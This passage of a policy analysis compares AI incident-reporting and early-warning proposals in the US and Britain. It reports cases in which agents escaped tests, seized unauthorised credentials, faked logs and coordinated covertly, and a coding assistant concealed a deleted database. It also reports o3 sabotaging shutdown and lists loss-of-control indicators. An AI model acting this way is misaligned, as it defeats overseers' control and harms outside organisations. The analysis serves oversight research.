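The Force has described reporting as an obligation without naming a law that requires it, and its statement specified no penalty or means of checking compliance. Existing laws on cyberattacks still apply, but they may not cover a case like the visa applications, in which the department's systems were not breached.

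The federal government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. Officials who can do that don't necessarily need a fine to get a company to respond to them. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, so companies can't look up the requirements in advance as they could with a statute.

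Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to create internal control teams, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news article from 4 December, the companies intend to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord.

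The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the task force will also be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A company that reports a failure to the Force is therefore reporting to a body that is in direct contact with prosecutors and includes the head of a regulator that can sue companies.

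Aviation did the opposite in the 1970s, when the FAA moved voluntary reports to NASA because pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that punished them. Hoefer sees the same difficulty for AI. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Michael could reduce the problem by limiting how officials may use voluntary reports, or by keeping those reports at the Commerce center, which cannot punish anyone.

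### Representative Moran's bill

Congress could replace the Force's demand with a legal duty. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, lists the kinds of incident that companies would have to report and sets deadlines of seven days and 48 hours, both shorter than California's normal limit of 15 days.

The list includes evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities, so the government could learn of a danger before anyone was harmed. The list would also cover more than the June order, under which the NSA assesses only hacking ability. A developer that found in testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have nobody to notify under that order.

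Capabilities are harder to define in law than break-ins. A model usually improves gradually, and developers test it many times during training, so the reporting duty needs a threshold for which result to report. The NSA's director already sets one for hacking, but it is classified. A company can't fairly be punished for failing to report a result that crosses a threshold it isn't allowed to know, so a compulsory system would need at least an approximate public version.

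### Exchanges between companies

AI companies also warn one another. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and helps everyone learn, while an incident report formally notifies a designated authority of a qualifying event.

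The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, threats to their systems and worrying new capabilities. The agreement focuses on risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. SAFE, another industry information-sharing scheme, has a wider scope.

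A narrow agreement suits competitors because a short list of subjects limits how much commercial information they have to reveal. Each company gains by hearing early about a trick that defeats a rival's safeguards, since the same trick may work against its own. Companies have less reason to tell rivals about an embarrassing failure in their own testing. The Forum's members agreed to inform one another, which leaves each to decide whether to tell a government.

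### Gains and losses from the American division

The United States divides much of the work by expertise. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian office, and it can handle details that would be dangerous to publish. CISA already receives reports of cyberattacks. Grabo's reasoning about warning work also supports leaving a subject to specialists if they can interpret the evidence by themselves, as they largely can with a model's hacking ability.

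It is much less true of an incident in which an AI agent finds an unknown flaw in common software, uses it to escape from a test and enters a hospital's network. The NSA would assess the agent's ability, the Treasury's clearinghouse would handle the flaw, the Commerce center the escape and CISA the intrusion. Each office would have an accurate account of its part, but an official who wanted to know whether agents were escaping more often because they had become better at finding flaws would need accounts from at least three of the four.

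The NSA comes closest to having all of these roles. It runs the assessments, helps with the clearinghouse and receives voluntary reports of control incidents. But an intelligence agency is badly placed to warn others, because it would have to declassify what it knew before telling a state emergency office or a small software company. Concentrating everything there would also create a target for malicious actors, whom the Congressional Research Service warns could be drawn to federal systems holding sensitive details about models.

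The Super Intelligence Force has a wide enough remit to combine the reports, but its four leaders all have other demanding jobs, and Michael still has to design its reporting process. Some proposals for a dedicated warning body would fill this gap with permanent staff.

Ordinary consumer harms fit these channels poorly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A chatbot that encourages self-harm isn't a cyberattack, and it may not be a control incident if it broke no limit set by its operator. The Force's demand could be read to cover such a case, but the Force issued it in response to agents that had acted outside their tests.

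### Britain's institute and the missing incident system

Britain also narrowed the work of its main AI office. The government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, with a remit that included their effects on society. In February 2025 it renamed the office the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

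The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute kept its research on loss of control, which has no human attacker. It mainly dropped subjects on which it had few technical advantages. A hiring tool that discriminates, for example, is a matter for lawyers and statisticians at least as much as for people who test models for dangerous knowledge. The main drawback is that no other office took over the job of watching for these harms across the whole economy.

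The institute is a research body without regulatory powers, and developers give it access voluntarily. It has a clearer purpose than the American center and, going by the Associated Press' comparison, a budget of about $80 million a year. Testing can also reveal incidents, and GovAI counts government evaluators among those who revealed this year's cases. But testers see only the models and situations they choose to examine, and learn little about what happens once a hospital or bank uses a model.

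The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 for a general system for collecting reports of AI incidents. British regulators already receive some reports within their own fields. For instance, the medicines regulator receives reports of faulty medical devices, and the data protection regulator receives reports of leaked personal information. The Centre objected that new kinds of harm may fall outside all of their fields, and that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong.

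It proposed that the government start small by reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services, asking regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were, and building a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a trial database. Beginning with the government's own systems is sensible because ministers can order departments to report without a new law, and the early reports would show what information is useful before companies had to supply it.

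A voluntary trial would still miss much of what happens in private companies. Britain had no compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI when Wei and Heim did their survey, five months after the institute was renamed.

Britain would have an advantage over the United States if it built a general system, because one minister could tell both the institute and the incident team to compare test results with reports from the field. The institute already belongs to the department where the Centre wanted to put the team. In the United States, the same instruction would have to reach the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA.

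## Proposed warning bodies for severe AI threats

Since 2024, researchers and former officials have proposed several US warning bodies for the most severe AI threats, but they disagree about what such a body should watch for. It could track events that undermine a developer's safety claims, dangerous abilities found in tests, signs that people are losing control of a model, or all three.

### Events that weaken a safety claim

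Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory US system that would cover only the most extreme threats. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He has in mind attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons made with AI's help and loss of control, any of which he thinks could kill thousands of people within months. The system has three phases:

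1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model is safe enough to release. One claim might be that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws. An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in that document.
2. **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency coordinates containment if the danger is still present.
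3. **Hardening defences.** The agency can demand records and access to the model to find the cause. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, even if only one of them had the incident.

Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to write fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that the model's safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. The emails weaken that claim, so the developer reports them six hours after discovering them, before the attack has reached the grid. The agency warns the grid's operators and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later, its investigators find a new trick for bypassing the model's filter in the logs. They require all developers to test for it before releasing a model.

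The limit to extreme threats keeps the work manageable, because developers of harmless systems have almost nothing to do and the agency doesn't have to read about every chatbot error. Ortega rejects the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard for this purpose because it covers too many harms and would leave a developer's staff to judge in the middle of a crisis whether an event "could plausibly" lead to disaster. Writing the safety case in advance lets staff make some of those judgments before a crisis.

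Within its narrow subject, the system has a low threshold for reporting. Ortega takes this idea from nuclear power, where an American operator had to report in 2024 that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

Developers write the claims that determine what they must report, so they have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that officials review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff would then have to judge what is unacceptable, which is the problem he was trying to avoid. He also does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

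Ortega's agency would both investigate and set requirements, two jobs that aviation gives to separate bodies. Combining them could prevent delays like the FAA's, but could also make developers more guarded with investigators.

### A clearinghouse for capabilities

Ortega's system depends on someone noticing an event after a model's release. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes that the government learn of a danger when testers first discover that a model can do something harmful. The paper calls such abilities dual-use capabilities because they may also help defenders. Examples include hacking and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers.

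Suppose that testers find that an unreleased model can discover flaws in the software that runs water plants. Nobody has misused the model, so an incident database would have nothing to record. Under this proposal, the information would pass through three groups:

- **Finders** discover the capability and report it. They include companies' own staff, government testers and independent researchers.
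- **A coordinator** in the government receives the reports, sorts them and sends the important ones on.
- **Defenders** are the agencies and companies that can act. They might fix the software, restrict access to the model or tighten export controls.

Each type of danger would have its own working group, led by the agency that knows the subject best, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. The proposal combines a single intake office with several specialist teams, much as the Coast Guard's reporting center does for accidents and pollution.

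Kraprayoon and colleagues expected the coordinator to need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report, compared with roughly $24 for NASA's aviation reporting system. NASA's analysts read a pilot's short account, while the coordinator's staff would have to understand technical test results and decide who could safely receive them. An office like this could not afford to take in every AI incident as well.

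The proposal would have put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The bureau was already receiving developers' test results under an order President Biden signed in 2023. Because a later administration might cancel the order, the proposal called for Congress to make reporting compulsory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The NSA now does part of this work through voluntary assessments of new models, but only for hacking.

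The bureau is also a regulator, which could discourage companies from reporting to it. Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that companies might be less worried about reporting to NIST, which is not a regulator.

The proposals focus on capabilities because incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. This argument is strong for biological weapons, since the first incident could be a pandemic. It is weaker for accidents that require no unusual ability. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations used basic techniques. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, but it needed to know that they would leave the test to do so.

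Kraprayoon and colleagues propose starting with a "fire alarm" for large, sudden jumps in ability and adding continuous monitoring only once the evidence of danger is stronger, so gradual improvement could also escape notice at first.

IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the longer report behind the proposal, adds that developers and officials need a common vocabulary for describing capabilities. Otherwise the coordinator would struggle to compare one company's "advanced" hacking result with another's "moderate" one.

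### Seven indicators of loss of control

A model's abilities show what it could do, while its behaviour may show whether people can still control it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the military method of indicators and indications to this second question. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and propose seven indicators:

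- **Scheming:** a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works on its operators or with other AI systems to get round controls. In one experiment, models learned to target susceptible users even when these were only 2% of the total.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, then invented more than 4,000 user records that hid the loss.
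- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials by Palisade Research, a group that studies such behaviour.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond what its operator allowed. Unexpected network connections are a typical sign.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A game-playing agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level ran past the coin when researchers moved it to the middle.
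- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually becomes less safe after release, for example because users reward agreeable answers over accurate ones.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven indicators have already occurred somewhere. They describe eleven groups of evidence but assign none of them to unauthorised resource acquisition, the indicator that most closely fits the break-ins of the following months.

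The comparison with military warning is loose. An army must move troops and supplies before it can invade, so those movements are evidence that it may invade. Most of the seven indicators are types of misbehaviour that a model could show for years without escaping anyone's control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 AI-written files as evidence of goal misgeneralisation, but human programmers write insecure code too. Someone watching for that indicator would find many cases but learn little about whether a model was likely to escape control.

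The list also omits a danger that the paper discusses. People could lose control gradually by relying on AI for more and more decisions until nobody can effectively overrule it. All seven indicators concern what a model does, and none measures how much people depend on it. To watch for this, a body could track, for example, how many of a bank's or ministry's automated decisions a person still reviews.

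### The 2026 breaches on the Institute's scale

The Institute's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published it in February 2026, before the breaches became public. They take no position on the current level, so the right-hand column below applies their wording independently, without the Institute's endorsement. "LOC" is their abbreviation for loss of control.

| Level | Main conditions in the Institute's wording | Do the 2026 breaches fit? |
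|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | "no observed LOC indications in research, testing, or production environments" | No |
| 1, low | "Indications observed exclusively in research environments or controlled evaluations" | Only if a break-in that starts in a test still counts as part of the test |
| 2, medium | "isolated production incidents", or several research findings on one indicator | Yes, but there are too many cases to call them isolated |
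| 3, high | "consistent patterns across different deployments or use cases"; two or more indicators "in the same system or context"; or growing frequency or sophistication | Yes |
| 4, severe | "Widespread production incidents"; three or more indicators "in a single case"; "strategic concealment"; "measurable harm"; or autonomous systems whose behaviours "actively undermine safety mechanisms" | Probably |
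| 5, emergency | Control "fundamentally compromised", correction "ineffective" and harm at scale; or misaligned action with "cascading effects across interconnected systems or critical infrastructure" | Probably not |

The case for Level 4 rests mainly on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents took credentials they had no permission to use, which is unauthorised resource acquisition, and faked some of their logs, which is deception. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an opinion article, describes secret message boards where the agents planned the attack and its cover-up. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, no human noticed the agents working together. The Institute's definition of manipulation includes coordinating with other AI systems to escape security controls, so the breach involved at least three indicators.

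Anthropic's break-ins are less severe on this scale. The company said in September that it had found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

The wording allows other answers. Level 4's first four conditions are separated only by semicolons, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't explain whether a case must meet all of them. If one is enough, the coding assistant that deleted a database had already reached Level 4 in 2025, since they link that case to three indicators. That would have left only one higher level for everything that has happened since. If a case must meet all four, the answer depends on the meaning of "widespread", which they don't quantify. Security researchers cited by The Nation believe that OpenAI's agents hit more than two dozen further sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed those incidents.

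"Production" is ambiguous too. Software is in production when people use it for real work. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but the systems they entered at Hugging Face were in production. The breach is a production incident if the word refers to the victim's systems, but it could fall as low as Level 1 if the word refers to the AI. Whether the models had been released doesn't settle the question, because one was already public and the other was not.

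The last of Level 4's conditions doesn't mention production. A model that disables its shutdown mechanism in a laboratory arguably undermines a safety mechanism while acting outside its limits, so a single experiment could meet the conditions for both Level 1 and Level 4.

A consistent pattern can also have an ordinary cause. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists reports of possible rogue behaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a company testing a model from China's Moonshot AI. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. That mistake would explain how the models got online, but not why they then attacked strangers' systems. Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* notes a further objection, that people had switched off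 some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The scale has no rule for behaviour under those conditions.

Level 5 is hard to defend because the companies regained control and the known damage was limited. The closest case involved RubyGems, a repository whose code much of the software industry uses. Researchers say that OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI calls the agents' actions "benign". If such packages had spread into other companies' products, "cascading effects" would have been a fair description.

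Tkeshelashvili and colleagues hope that the levels will help officials and companies agree on responses in advance, but they leave the responses to later publications. They don't say who would declare a level or whether it would apply to one model, one company or the whole industry. They also don't say when old evidence stops counting, so a return to Level 0 may be impossible. They warn that by Level 4 the systems concerned may already be in use at scale, which would leave little time to act on the warning.

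### A fusion center for misuse

The Institute's method is for monitoring models. Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) focuses more on people who would use them to cause harm. Hersman, who once directed the Pentagon agency responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and AI companies would exchange classified information.

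Hersman illustrates what happens without such a body with a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced the company to withdraw it, along with Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow way of bypassing the safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the two sides had to invent rules during the crisis because they had no shared facts.

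One proposal for a warning body would start with biology. In a 2025 benchmark, AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, although the benchmark measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. AI companies can see suspicious questions about viruses that intelligence agencies can't, but they don't know which groups the agencies are following.

The center would combine those two kinds of information, test models in classified facilities and warn officials in a crisis. Companies would share only what helps to identify a threat, such as patterns of suspicious use, high-risk prompts and test results, and would not hand over identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Hersman wants strict barriers to stop officials from using the information to punish a company, and would keep the center out of law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. Like NASA's reporting system, the center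 would depend on people trusting that a report won't be used against them.

Her plan also addresses a legal problem with reporting dangerous capabilities. Export control laws restrict sharing information that could help others make weapons, so a laboratory that reports a dangerous finding may risk prosecution. A formal center could set out who may receive such findings and how.

Hersman wants the center to complement existing bodies. Most of its intended work concerns malicious users, so AI agents that escape a test on their own would fall near the edge of its remit or outside it.

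IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a wider version, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would bring together all federal information on AI risk. The Commerce Department's testing center would contribute reports from companies and outside evaluations. The Director now leads the Super Intelligence Force, so part of this arrangement may happen without a new body.

### A weekly council

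The widest of these proposals comes from Jen Easterly. The Oman Observer published it without a byline as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (25 August 2026), but the writer recalls leading CISA from 2021 to 2025, as Easterly did. The career described in the article also matches Axios's description of her as a former NSA deputy for counterterrorism.

She wants the government to convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would look at open-weight and foreign models as well as American commercial ones, and try to identify "the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us".

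Each meeting would produce a classified assessment that sets out the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

Easterly's main precedent is the period before 11 September 2001, when different officials held separate pieces of evidence about the plot. Her cases, like Grabo's, benefit from hindsight. She accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action.

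Like the Watch Committee of the 1950s, the council would work on a weekly schedule, but it would cover a far wider subject. It may avoid the committee's search for agreement, because Easterly's assessment would set out the evidence on both sides. She doesn't mention a permanent staff like the committee's. She thinks the council needs no new agency or law, which would make it quick to set up but leave companies free to withhold information.

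### Minor events before severe ones

Limiting a body to extreme threats can mean restricting the subjects it covers or restricting reports to events that have already become serious. Ortega's limit is of the first kind, since a minor event counts if it weakens a claim about an extreme danger. This makes his design better at catching early signs than California's law, under which an event usually counts only once it has caused death or injury.

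The more damaging restriction in his design is that it covers only models the public can use. It would exclude any unreleased model among those that escaped OpenAI's test environment in late May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

The duty to report an escape by a public model would depend on what the model's safety case claimed. If the developer had argued that the model lacked the skill to break into a network, a successful break-in would weaken that argument, but if the developer had relied on safeguards, an escape with the safeguards switched off might not weaken it.

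Ortega notes that developers could, in principle, also write safety cases for internal use. OpenAI would then have had to argue that its agents could not leave the test environment, and the May escapes would have directly contradicted that argument. This change would bring the early signs within the remit without adding a new subject.

The May escapes would have been less relevant to the other narrow designs. They revealed no new dangerous ability for a capabilities clearinghouse to report and no malicious user for a fusion center to follow. They would have counted as indications on the Institute's list, and Easterly's council would have discussed them if OpenAI had brought them to a meeting. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the public cases may be "the tip of the iceberg" and wants companies to share more information with the government.

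Small events can matter even when none leads directly to a disaster. In the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) expect civilian technologies to cause smaller, more frequent security surprises whose combined effect is strategic. They give AI-made disinformation as an example. Ortega's agency would have trouble dealing with that combined effect, because a safety case covers one developer's model and a single disinformation campaign might not weaken the case's claims. The council could look at the campaigns together.

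### Who decides what is major

A body with a wide remit still needs to choose what to escalate, and Langan Riekhof and Lin show how hard it is to write a rule for that. To decide whether a surprise is strategic, they consider who caused it, whether it caught a responsible decision-maker unprepared, how much it disrupted, and whether it required a major response. The last criterion makes the definition partly circular, because an event becomes strategic when policymakers treat it as such. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore call the classification "a somewhat discretionary decision". A historian can classify events this way afterwards, but a warning officer has to decide before anyone has responded.

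Their main AI example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 shocked US policymakers, who had assumed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale, partly because American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Most AI researchers weren't shocked, since they could follow the company's progress through publications. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the policymakers' shock on the lack of regular contact between officials and researchers.

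Of the proposed bodies, only the one with a wide remit, Easterly's council, would clearly have covered R1, because it would review foreign developers' capabilities every week. R1 fit the narrower remits less well, since it was not an incident or a sign that anyone was losing control. A capabilities clearinghouse would have covered any dangerous skills it had, but the surprise was who had built it and with what chips. The council's members would also have included people who already had the information policymakers lacked.

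The same members would, however, be judging events at their own companies. A company has an interest in describing its escaped agent as a minor testing error, and perhaps in describing a Chinese rival's model as a major threat. The council would therefore need information that its members don't control, such as government test results and reports from organisations that agents have attacked.

The other designs assign the decision differently. In Ortega's system, the developer decides first whether an event weakens a claim. The clearinghouse's coordinator decides which capabilities deserve attention and uses expected deaths as the test for involving the president. The Institute's levels come closest to a published standard, but two careful readers could place the same breach three levels apart.

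Easterly leaves the final choice to one White House official. This makes responsibility clear, but an official who hears a plausible, dangerous scenario every week may stop reacting. To help with this, Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest appointing a permanent devil's advocate who makes decision-makers consider unlikely events, and reviewing, after a surprise, both why analysts didn't warn officials and why officials didn't prepare. Reviewers could use the council's weekly assessments as a dated record of what the official had known.

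## A test of escalation rules on ten AI incidents

A written rule for passing incidents upward would leave less to one official's judgment. Gomez and colleagues wrote one and tested it on ten real cases in 2026. The rule is for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries, a later and rarer decision than whether a monitoring body should look into it. But the weaknesses they found would affect any body that sorts reports.

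### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The rule has three outcomes. "Escalate" means asking other governments for a coordinated response. "Alert" means warning those who could help or who may have the same weakness. "Discard" means the incident needs no international action, though a company or national authority may still follow it up. The user works through eight criteria in order and stops when an answer settles the outcome:

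1. **Cause.** Was an AI system a cause of the incident? If not, discard it. The user also records how confident the answer is.
2. **Scope.** Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmation that they are contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? Any yes means escalate, even before harm occurs.
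4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. **Severity.** Has any one type of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or does containing it require action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
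8. **Near miss.** Would an averted incident have been severe, and could the same failure occur at other developers or in other countries? If so, alert. If not, discard.

The immediate triggers work like WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report.

### The ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues took nine cases from the AI Incident Database and added an alleged ricin plot. They wanted to cover the main severe risks (weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation) and newer problems such as poisoned training data.

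| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok make non-consensual sexualised images of real people, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread |
| Chatbots from several companies contribute to users' psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
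| Russian military intelligence funds a campaign of AI-made fake news | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| A Russian-linked network of websites plants propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
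| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Cause |
| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI does not tell police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | Cause |

The near-miss criterion works well in the Moltbook case. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes, and the company secured it within hours, so little harm followed. A criminal who got in first could have done a great deal of harm, and other platforms may have the same flaw.

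The programmer's case is a less clear near miss, because nobody averted anything. The agent published its attack, and the harm was small because it had only one target. Gomez and colleagues counted it as a near miss because many agents retaliating in the same way could cause severe harm. By that reasoning, almost any small misdeed by an AI system could count as one.

### What a walkthrough can establish

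The method resembles a tabletop exercise. The researchers ran a case through the questions, noted where the answer was unclear, and then changed a fact to see whether the outcome changed. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, missing data and questions in the wrong order.

This test can't measure how often the rule gives the right answer. All ten cases were already public, and they are not ten separate tests, because the poisoned training data was part of the wider Russian campaign. The sample included no routine reports, which a working system would receive in large numbers. The same people wrote and applied the rule, and no separate panel decided the correct outcomes, whereas experts did so when Edelstein and colleagues tested WHO's questions.

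The scoring wasn't fully consistent either. The paper puts the total psychological harm at Level 4 in one place but says elsewhere that neither this case nor the Grok images reached Level 4. Both cases escalate anyway because the harm crossed borders, but a rule based on severity alone would have given different results depending on which score was used.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, summarise three design patterns that can make a reporting system miss serious incidents: requiring confirmed harm, judging incidents one at a time, and using legal thresholds that staff can't test quickly. The ten cases also showed a problem with harms that never stop.

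In California, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only if it leads to an injury, which the developer that noticed the theft may never see. Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the developing danger and its results.

Their example of the problem is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because the activity fell below its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Yet their own rule excludes the shooting under its first criterion, because ChatGPT was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack.

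The police are probably the right people to receive reports of this kind of threat. But they would see one threat at a time, and might never learn that a company had set its threshold for reporting too high. A monitoring body could notice that only if its remit included dangers that AI companies detect as well as those that AI systems cause.

### Judging incidents one at a time

One of the Grok images might rate only Level 2 or 3, while millions of them amount to a much larger harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore group related incidents within fixed periods:

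- 30 days if they share a technical component, such as the same model or training data;
- 60 days if they share a type of product or group of users;
- 90 days if different models show the same behaviour, because such patterns take longer to notice across companies.

A developer can reliably check only for shared technical components. The other comparisons require records from several companies, so a central body would have to make them.

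Even a central body with those records could have missed the Russian campaign. Three of its four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors linked the incidents, sometimes months or years after one occurred. The rule includes no way to reopen a closed period.

The choice of period also depends on how investigators describe a cause. Gomez and colleagues finished their analysis before the Hugging Face breach, but their rule can be applied to it. OpenAI had seen models escape a test environment in late May, about seven weeks before it detected the breach. If investigators blamed a fault in the test software for both incidents, the 30-day period would have ended and they would judge the breach on its own. If they blamed the models' tendency to leave test environments, the 90-day period would still be open and they would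 judge the two together.

Grouping also requires agreement on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, including whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people.

### Thresholds nobody can measure

The EU's AI Act makes certain breaches of fundamental-rights obligations reportable. To apply this quickly, a developer's staff would need a list of those obligations, an understanding of what breaches each one, and signs of a breach they could see in their own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is also hard to apply, because developers rarely learn what happens to a user's health. Each company may set its own threshold or wait for proof.

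Gomez and colleagues want officials and developers to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, shows what these might look like. A failure that affects a critical service can count as major if, for example, it reaches more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check those figures in its own records. An AI developer would need substitutes based on what it can observe, such as how often its chatbot encourages self-harm.

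The researchers' own severity scale had the same weakness. Its upper levels describe tangible damage, so they fit a power cut better than emotional dependence on a chatbot. Because it scores each type of harm separately, several Level 3 harms never add up to Level 4. It also gives no extra weight to harm to children. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

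### Harms that never stop

The mental-health risks that OpenAI measured among ChatGPT's users are one such harm, or "standing condition". Anthropic found another when it searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might weaken users' grasp of reality or their own judgment. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and mild forms in about one in 50 to one in 70. Moderate and severe forms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

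A chatbot available worldwide always meets the criterion on spread, so the alarm would be permanent. Officials would soon ignore it and might then miss a real deterioration.

The researchers propose escalating when the harm changes abnormally, not whenever it is present. They take the idea from finance, where supervisors know that some fraud will always occur. Banks compare their losses with an expected range and escalate when the amount or the rate of increase exceeds an agreed limit. DORA is a related precedent because it makes firms combine recurring failures over six months, but its limits are fixed numbers, so fraud monitoring is the closer model for detecting change.

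AI companies would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure overlap but can't be compared directly. They would also have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Then they, or a regulator, would have to set the limits.

Setting the baseline is the contentious part, because it treats the present level of harm as normal. Companies now in effect set their own baselines by deciding which rates they will accept. A limit on change can miss a slow rise. If the limit were 5% a month, a harm growing by 2% a month would never reach it, but would be about 27% larger after a year. A sensible rule would therefore need a ceiling on the level of harm as well as a limit on change. It would also have to track both the rate and the number of people affected, since the number can double while the rate stays the same.

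### The discarded cases

All three discarded incidents failed one of the first two criteria, so their severity did not affect the decision. This matters most for the alleged ricin plot, because ricin, a poison, could have set off the immediate trigger for weapons.

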